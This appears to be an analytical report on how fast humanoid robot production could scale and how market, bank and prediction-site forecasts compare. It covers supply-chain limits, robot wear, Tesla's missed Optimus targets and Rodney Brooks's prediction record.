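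The other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid would earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours, at twice the average worker's pace, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens this to 1–2 years to include the cost of new factories and the extra expense of building them quickly. It then halves that estimate because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's cost.

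Both methods therefore give a doubling time of about a year, but the estimate is rough, since the note later gives "a few years." Either is slower than the growth in Denain and Rivière's scenario, where output rises from 200,000 to 5–10 million humanoids a year in three years, doubling every six to eight months without any help from robots. This is possible because humanoids would still be a tiny industry that could take workers, buildings and machines from much larger ones. Forethought's doubling time matters more later, once few of these resources are left to take and the whole stock of factories has to grow.

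In the LessWrong discussion, Todd points out that in the first few years robots would mostly replace factory workers who aren't scarce. He expects robots to matter more once companies struggle to hire enough people. Robots could help sooner with jobs that delay everything else, such as building factories around the clock.

Growth could then accelerate, because practice makes robots cheaper to build. Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate doubles. If the first doubling takes a year, nine doublings, or about a 500-fold increase, would take nine years at a constant growth rate. They would take about seven years if the growth rate doubled after every five doublings, just over five years if it doubled after every three, and two years if it doubled after every one. The evidence for these rates comes from other industries because there is no reliable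 data for robots.

Forethought thinks doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, by analogy with how fast fruit flies and rats multiply, but that would require technology nobody has. A commenter on the note's LessWrong version, *The industrial explosion*, objects that robot factories also need energy and raw materials, which would become more expensive as demand rose. Forethought accepts a version of this objection, that any one kind of machine or infrastructure can hold back the rest if it is slow to get cheaper.

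### Magnets, chips and trade barriers

Denain and Rivière add up the world's supply of each component as though any factory could buy it, which may not be true of magnets. Compact electric motors usually depend on strong rare-earth magnets. Most of these come from China, which began requiring export licenses for some of them in April 2025. The amount of magnet material may not be a severe limit worldwide, because ten million humanoids would need only about 2.2 times the servo motors that factories already make. But an American maker that can't get a license can't build robots, even if there are enough magnets worldwide.

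The United States has its own barriers, including the rules that generally keep new foreign-made robots off the market. *US humanoid supply chains pivot away from China* (Lin, 2026) reports that American companies are turning to Taiwan, whose suppliers are moving from individual parts to complete actuator modules. Buying from Taiwan reduces the risk of a supply cutoff, but it gives up some of the advantage of Chinese clusters, where suppliers and robot makers work close together and can fix problems quickly.

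In a divided market, the world total could hide a large difference between countries. A Chinese company that broke ground right after a shock at the end of 2027 could be producing robots by the second half of 2028. A Western company that needed a new plant would begin production around the start of 2030, unless it converted a car factory or, like Tesla, had started building early.

AI chips, which Denain and Rivière's tables don't include, could also limit output. Musk told investors in July that Tesla wouldn't have enough chips to scale up Optimus unless it built its own chip factory. He was promoting that factory, but the concern is reasonable, since robots would compete with data centers for advanced chips. Chip plants are also much harder to build than gearbox plants.

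### Robots that wear out

In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee predicts it will take 10–20 years to get from a working prototype with human-like abilities to 100 million or more affordable, easily repaired robots. He agrees that production growth becomes predictable once it is under way, but says a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor isn't worth buying. His example is Starship, whose sidewalk delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere.

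Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, thinks robots' "brains" are a bigger problem than their bodies. She asks whether people should simply extrapolate once production of good enough robots is clearly doubling every year. If output reached 10 million a year at the end of 2030 and then doubled annually, makers would have built 100 million robots by the end of 2033, six years after the shock. If output started from 3 million a year instead, they would reach that total in mid-2035. Both dates are earlier than Lee's range, and neither calculation subtracts robots that have worn out.

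Wear could greatly reduce the number of robots that a given output keeps in service. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Todd's post calculated that a car driven 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years, compared with 45,000 for the average American driver, and would need about 22 times as much maintenance. If each humanoid needed a full set of replacement gearboxes after a year of such use, much of the new gearbox supply would go into repairs. If robots lasted one year instead of three, the same yearly output would maintain a fleet only a third as large.

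## When do forecasters expect widespread deployment, and how have earlier forecasts done?

Most market researchers and banks expect annual shipments of humanoids to reach a million between 2030 and 2033. At the growth rates they assume, the fleet would reach ten million in the mid-2030s. Forecasters have often underestimated how many humanoids would sell and been too optimistic about how soon the robots would do useful work.

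### Forecasts of shipments

One of the lowest forecasts is 60,000 humanoids in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030. TechNode doesn't name the forecaster, but it printed these figures with Smart Analytics Global's count for the first half of 2026, so they probably come from that firm. The implied doubling time is

$$T = \frac{48 \text{ months}}{\log_2(500{,}000/60{,}000)} \approx 15.7 \text{ months}$$

Shipments have recently doubled every five to eight months, so the forecast assumes that growth will soon slow to half its current pace or less.

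If shipments grew by a steady 70% a year, makers would ship about 60,000, 102,000, 173,000, 294,000 and 500,000 robots in the five years to 2030, or 1.13 million in total. Morgan Stanley puts the world's labour force at 4 billion people in its model of the robot market, according to FNArena (2025). Even if all 1.13 million robots were still working at the end of 2030, there would be one for every 3,500 workers. If the same growth continued, yearly shipments would pass a million in 2032. If each robot worked for three years, the number in use would pass ten million in 2035.

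Bank of America is more optimistic. Fortune (2026) reports that its March 2026 forecast has shipments rising from 90,000 humanoids in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030, and the fleet reaching 3 billion by 2060. Shipments would double every 13 months until 2030, when the fleet would be about 2.2 million. After that, the fleet would need to double only every 35 months on average to reach 3 billion by 2060. It would pass ten million in 2033 if the fast growth continued, or in 2037 if growth slowed immediately to the long-run average.

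Omdia's forecast is vaguer. It expects that yearly shipments of "advanced robots" could pass a million by the early 2030s, according to Chan.

The forecasts for 2026 can soon be checked, but they will be hard to score because it is unclear which robots they include. Counterpoint Research counted more than 38,000 shipments in the first nine months, so a total of 60,000 would require about 22,000 in the last quarter, over a third more than in the previous quarter. By that count, Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 would require about 52,000, which looks out of reach. But the Chinese industry body that counted over 40,000 robots in the first half alone might well report 90,000 for the year.

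### Metaculus and its household robots

The website Metaculus collects forecasts from the public and scores them for accuracy, so its users have less reason than a bank or a robot maker to favour a particular answer. Some of its questions on robots came out alongside Denain and Rivière's report in April 2026.

Those questions suggest that forecasters expect a large jump in ability. In early December, Metaculus' *Questions by exmateriae* listed an 80% chance that an organization or state will launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031. If makers shipped only 500,000 humanoids in 2030, at the $37,000 that IDTechEx expects them to cost, sales would be $18.5 billion. Spending 27 times that amount on factories would make sense only if the backers expected a far bigger market, although the project could also cover drones and other robots.

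Forecasters' median date for general-purpose robots that can build a small house on their own is August 2032. The median date for robots that can build a personal computer is August 2030, according to Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*. Only 16 people forecast the first date, and only 19 forecast the second.

In an October 2025 snapshot from Metaculus (2024), a slightly larger group of 53 forecasters put the first reliable general household robot in August 2032, with a range from 2029 to 2038.

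Sales forecasts for household robots are harder to reconcile with the market researchers' numbers. In October 2025, 23 forecasters on Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) expected total sales of 3.47 million humanoids for domestic tasks before 2031. That is three times what the 500,000 forecast implies for all uses combined. Smart Analytics Global doesn't expect general-purpose household humanoids to reach a mass market within five years, so it and the Metaculus forecasters disagree mainly about household robots.

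The household estimate is also very uncertain. A year earlier, the median on Metaculus was 4.7 million, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 1.6 million to 11.3 million. The median then fell by a quarter over the year, while humanoid shipments grew about fivefold.

### Billions of robots by 2040 or 2045

Forecasts for the 2040s differ from other forecasts mainly in how long they assume fast growth will last. The World Economic Forum's *Humanoid robots offer both disruption and promise* (2025) suggests that billions of humanoids could be operating by 2040. Makers will have shipped roughly 75,000 in total by the end of 2026, so reaching two billion by 2040 would require the number in use to double about every 11 months for around 13 years.

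Citi expects 1.3 billion "AI-robots" by 2035 and 4 billion by 2050. These figures cover all kinds of robots, and makers already build 33 million wheeled ones a year, so the forecast is of little use for predicting the number of humanoids.

The boldest forecast is *Android Dreams* (2025), an essay by someone who worked on AI for robots at Tesla and Dyna Robotics. It predicts that AI-controlled robots will make up half of the world's GDP by 2045. The author's summary, reproduced in Gold's *Research Notes*, also predicts general-purpose AI for physical work by 2031 and more robots than people by 2045. If all those robots were humanoids, their number would have to double about every 13 months for 19 years. Bank of America expects shipments to grow at least that fast until 2030, but the growth would have to last almost five times as long.

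### The forecasts against the three thresholds

An asterisk marks a date calculated from the forecast's figures, usually by extending its growth rate. The last column is based on the earlier estimate that 86 million robots could do a tenth of paid physical work, and on the generous assumption that every robot in the fleet is working.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Interest in the outcome | Million shipped in a year | Fleet of ten million | Tenth of physical work |
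|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global, 2026 | 500,000 shipped in 2030 | sells market research | 2032* | 2035* | 2039* |
| Bank of America, March 2026 | 1.2 million shipped in 2030, 3 billion robots by 2060 | sells services to investors | 2030 | 2033–2037* | 2036–2046* |
| Omdia, June 2026 | over a million a year by the early 2030s | sells market research | early 2030s | no date | no date |
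| Morgan Stanley, July 2026 | 50,000 in China in 2026 | sells services to investors | no date | no date | no date |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | 3.47 million household humanoids sold before 2031 | scores for accuracy | by 2030* | after 2030* | no date |
| World Economic Forum, June 2025 | billions in use by 2040 | large companies fund it | before 2040* | before 2040* | before 2040* |
| *Android Dreams*, November 2025 | half of world GDP by 2045 | author has worked for robot companies | before 2045* | before 2045* | before 2045* |

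Most of the dates in the last two columns are extrapolations, not anyone's predictions. They assume that the fleet keeps doubling every 13 to 16 months into the late 2030s, which would require buyers to find work for all those robots.

### Why forecasters disagree

Market researchers start from current sales and assume a rate at which growth will slow. Their forecasts depend more on that assumption than on the starting figure. Denain and Rivière calculated that if growth didn't slow at all, there would be about 75 million humanoids by 2031, but they call this extrapolation much more speculative than those for other robots.

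Other forecasters expect a jump in robots' abilities, which would make past sales a poor guide to future ones. Denain and Rivière assume such a jump at the end of 2027 in their own forecast of 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, expects a breakthrough in two to ten years, which is consistent with almost every forecast in the table.

A third group looks at how slowly earlier machines spread. Its best-known member is the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who has built humanoids since 1992. One company he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, and another, Rethink Robotics, sold factories thousands of humanoids with arms but no legs. His current company sells wheeled robots for warehouses, so he has a stake in the argument too.

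Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, says that people confuse four kinds of progress:

- A research idea takes 10–20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer.
- Hype can spread within months.
- Wide adoption takes decades. Even software, which costs nothing to copy, typically takes 20 years or more.
- Reshaping the economy takes over 50 years of large-scale use.

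Self-driving cars are his main example. In 1987 he first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway, and in 2012 he first rode in a forerunner of Google's Waymo taxis. Waymo now has permission to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars. He writes that "getting things to work at scale is orders of magnitude harder" than winning the first few dozen customers.

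Brooks is especially scornful of a humanoid company's chief executive who predicted that 10% of American households would have robots by 2030. That would be about 13 million robots, more than five times the worldwide total for all uses implied by Bank of America's forecast.

One objection is that AI has recently improved much faster than these precedents suggest. In XDOF's tests on real robots, for example, the success rate of OpenAI's models doubled in two months. Developers can also send a new policy to every existing robot within a day, whereas a new kind of car takes years to replace the old ones.

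This is a good answer to Brooks's first time scale and a weaker one to his third. Even with faster research, gearboxes would wear out just as quickly, robots would still need safety certification, and warehouse managers would still have to agree to change how their warehouses run. Whether self-driving cars are the right precedent depends on what held them back. In a conversation with Timothy B. Lee, Ajeya Cotra said she thinks the main obstacle for both cars and humanoids is insufficient intelligence. If she is right, cars spread slowly because the AI took so long, and robots could spread much faster once their AI works. Lee said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, but he expected a shortage of robot bodies.

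Brooks also describes hardware that spread faster than he expected. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026. He calls this growth of 38% a year very high for any complex technology. If the total number of humanoids shipped grew at that rate from 75,000 at the end of 2026, it would reach ten million in about 2042. The total grew much faster than that in 2026, when it almost quadrupled.

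Humanoids already far outnumber Waymo's taxis. But the taxis carry paying passengers all day with occasional human help, while most humanoids perform in shows or record training data. Brooks's precedents are therefore a poor guide to when makers will ship a million robots, but a better guide to when robots will do a tenth of physical work.

### Tesla's moving target

Tesla has missed its targets for Optimus by wide margins. In mid-2024, according to a comment on Metaculus, Elon Musk was aiming for one thousand to a few thousand robots doing useful work in Tesla's factories in 2025. In January 2025 he predicted that Tesla would build 10,000 that year, according to 尝鲜派's *Optimus量产延期，进厂干活的时间表又要推迟了？* (2026). Outside estimates of the number it built or shipped range from a few hundred or fewer to almost 800, which is at most 8% of the 10,000 he predicted.

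| Date of statement | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | 1,000 to a few thousand robots doing useful work in 2025 | none doing useful work, Musk admitted in January 2026 |
| January 2025 | 10,000 built in 2025 | at most about 800 |
| Before 2026 | third version unveiled in early 2026 | moved to July–August, then possibly only a video first |
| October 2026 | video of tasks that nobody programmed in advance, within two months | due by late December 2026 |
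| October 2026 | deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027 | not yet due |
| December 2026 | useful robots at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027 | not yet due |

News reports have sometimes been more optimistic than Musk. In March 2026, two months after he admitted that no Optimus was doing useful work, Fortune reported that the robots were "logging paid hours" in Tesla's factories. The same article quoted his warning that the rollout would be "agonizingly slow."

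*Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that when Tesla began producing Optimus in October 2026, it still had to make sure the robot wouldn't wear out after a month of use. Musk told investors not to expect large sales in 2027.

At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December, Musk said he expected a useful Optimus at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027. *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* (Hale, 2026) reports that he had given the same window in October, and on neither occasion said how many robots Tesla would build. Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) describes nearly everything announced at the meeting as "a target rather than a delivery". 尝鲜派 reports that Musk also admitted production of the third version was eight months behind plan.

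In January 2025, Tesla expected to have large numbers of Optimus robots in less than a year, and in December 2026 it still expected them to be about a year away. The targets differ somewhat, because Tesla now has a production line and is promising far more than 10,000 robots. But the expected date moved back by about two years in the 23 months between the statements.

Musk has strong reasons to set early dates. He expects Optimus to eventually bring in about 80% of Tesla's revenue, according to 量子位. The same article says that building a million robots would take 14 million strain wave reducers, six times what the world now makes. That implies current output of about 2.3 million, about a fifth of Denain and Rivière's figure of 12 million. If the lower number is right, Tesla's line couldn't run at full speed until suppliers had greatly expanded, even if Tesla solved the problems with the hands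 and the AI.

If the line reached its planned rate of a million robots a year by the end of 2027, Tesla alone would meet the volume threshold in 2028. The forecast of 500,000 by 2030 implies worldwide shipments of about 173,000 in 2028. At least one of the two, Tesla's plan or the forecast, must be badly wrong, and Tesla's record suggests that its plan is more likely to be wrong.

Forecasters have adjusted to this record, perhaps too much. In October 2024, Metaculus' *Will Tesla be able to mass produce humanoid robots* (2024) showed a 33% chance that Tesla would mass produce them by the end of 2027. By September 2025 the estimate had fallen to 8%, according to Metaculus' *Will China be able to mass produce humanoid robots* (2024). Commenters noted that the Tesla question counts just 1,000 robots as mass production. Tesla now plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots just to practise tasks, and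 a tenth of that number would meet the threshold if built by the end of 2027.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

Forecasts of total sales, by contrast, have tended to be too low. In early June 2026, Chan reported that Morgan Stanley expected China's humanoid sales to reach 28,000 that year. By 1 July the bank had raised its forecast to 50,000 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*).

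The first number, 28,000, was clearly too low. Chinese customers bought about 78% of the world's humanoids in the first half of the year. If that share held through September, they bought about 30,000 of the humanoids in Counterpoint's count for the first nine months, which already exceeds 28,000 with three months left in the year.

The new forecast could be too high or about right, depending on what it covers. If it covers robots bought in China, sales would have to rise from about 12,500 in the third quarter to 20,000 in the fourth. If it covers robots shipped by Chinese companies, which make about 95% of the total, they would need to ship 14,000 in the fourth quarter, slightly fewer than in the third.

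Morgan Stanley's price forecast may already be out of date. According to Chan, the bank estimated that the average price could fall from $46,000 in 2025 to about $21,000 by 2050. But IDC's figures for 2025 imply an average of about $24,000 per robot, and Unitree's average was about the same. The bank may be counting fewer small models, but Unitree's average fell by 72% in two years, so a fall of 54% in 25 years looks very cautious.

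Bettors on Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money, made similar mistakes. In June 2025, in a set of markets that includes *Will 100K humanoid robots be manufactured before 2028*, they gave a 77% chance that makers would build 50,000 humanoids in total before 2028. By Counterpoint's count, makers reached that total around September 2026, more than a year before the deadline. Bettors gave a 74% chance of reaching 100,000, which makers should pass by the middle of 2027 even if shipments stop growing. They also gave a 20% chance of reaching a million before 2028, which now looks almost impossible.

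These markets are small, and their prices can contradict one another. The same list gave an 88% chance of at least 5,000 robots and a 91% chance of at least 10,000, though the higher total can't be more likely than the lower one. RemNi's market *Will 1M humanoid robots be manufactured before 2033*, which counts cumulative production, put the chance at 76% in December 2025. Even the forecast of 500,000 shipments in 2030 implies that makers will reach a million two years before the deadline. A commenter on an earlier copy of RemNi's market expected fewer than 2,500 robots a year until 2030, but AgiBot and Unitree each shipped about twice that many in 2025.

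Sceptics also underestimated how much money investors would put into humanoids. State of AI, a yearly review of the industry, admits that it was "right about the product and wrong about the capital". Investment rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to roughly $3 billion in 2025, although customers had yet to find much work for the robots.

Forecasters have also raised their odds of a cheap robot that can learn. In autumn 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 45–48% chance that a general-purpose robot costing under $20,000 would be able to learn new tasks from video before 2030. By July 2026, 112 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* put the chance at 74%. Many humanoids already cost less than $20,000, so the outcome depends mostly on whether they can learn.

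### Forecasts of what the robots would do

Predictions of what work humanoid robots would do have been less accurate than predictions of how many would sell. Fortune reports that Counterpoint projected logistics, carmaking and other manufacturing would account for 72% of installations by 2027. In the first half of 2026, manufacturing and logistics made up about 18% of shipments, according to Counterpoint, so their share would have to quadruple in about a year and a half to meet the projection.

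It could happen if Tesla, UBTECH and others installed enough robots in their own or their customers' factories, since Counterpoint counts installations as well as sales. But most of the growth in the third quarter of 2026 came from robots that greet or entertain the public. Fortune summarized the outlook by calling truck unloading "a 2027 story" and placing household help in the 2040s. The 2027 forecast now depends on companies that still describe most of their warehouse projects as experiments.

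### Scoring Brooks

Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored it every year since, so his record is unusually easy to check. The table shows the predictions most closely related to humanoid robots, with the results he gave in a mid-2026 review.

| Prediction | Date | Result by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home | not before 2026 | no demonstration yet |
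| Same robot as an expensive product | not before 2030 | open |
| Same robot as an affordable product | not before 2035 | open |
| Laboratory robot that takes a parcel from a vehicle into a house | not before 2025 | no plausible demonstration yet |
| Parcel robots in regular use | not before 2028 | scored as correct, 18 months early |
| Robot that physically helps elderly people with several tasks | not before 2028 | scored as correct, 18 months early |
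| Dexterous robot hands generally available | between 2030 and 2040 | open |

On this list Brooks hasn't been wrong yet. He says that, if anything, his predictions have been a little too optimistic.

But a prediction that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year can be wrong only if it happens before then. Someone who had said "not before 2100" for every item would have the same score so far. Of the predictions in the table, only the one about hands has a latest date, and Brooks added "I hope!" to it. His record is good evidence that the optimists of 2018 were too early, but it doesn't show when humanoid robots will be widely deployed.

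The early scores for the predictions about parcel robots and help for elderly people were also risky, because general AI models got much better at controlling robots that autumn. The scores still seem likely to hold, because the best models rarely got a dish into a dishwasher in Artificial Analysis' simulated tests, and helping a person out of bed is much harder and more dangerous.

In 2025, Brooks made a new prediction that the dexterity of humanoid robots in actual use will "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036." This will be hard to score, since "pathetic" isn't a measurement and he allows that dexterity may improve markedly by then. Naming ten household tasks and a success rate would make the prediction easier to test. His reasons are more specific. He thinks companies are collecting the wrong data and training robots to learn the wrong thing. That claim will be tested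 sooner, as the datasets grow from one million hours to ten million.

He also predicts that walking humanoids will remain too unsafe to be near people unless someone invents new mechanical systems. He estimates that the danger rises roughly with the cube of the robot's weight. By that rule, a 35 kg robot is an eighth as dangerous as a 70 kg one, which helps explain why makers can put small models in shops and theme parks. But a robot that light can't carry much or support an elderly person who is about to fall.

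Some of his criticisms of current robots are already dated. In January 2026 he wrote that humanoids had a battery life of minutes and did no practical work. Current models run for two to eight hours on a charge, and Digit moves bins at a GXO warehouse, although it does little else.

Brooks predicted in September 2025 that companies would keep the name "humanoid" while replacing legs with wheels and five-fingered hands with simple grippers, and this is already coming true. IDC counts wheeled robots as humanoids, and Galbot, whose robot has wheels, ranked third in the world in the first half of 2026. If the definition keeps widening, makers could ship a million "humanoids" in a year without having solved walking or hand dexterity.
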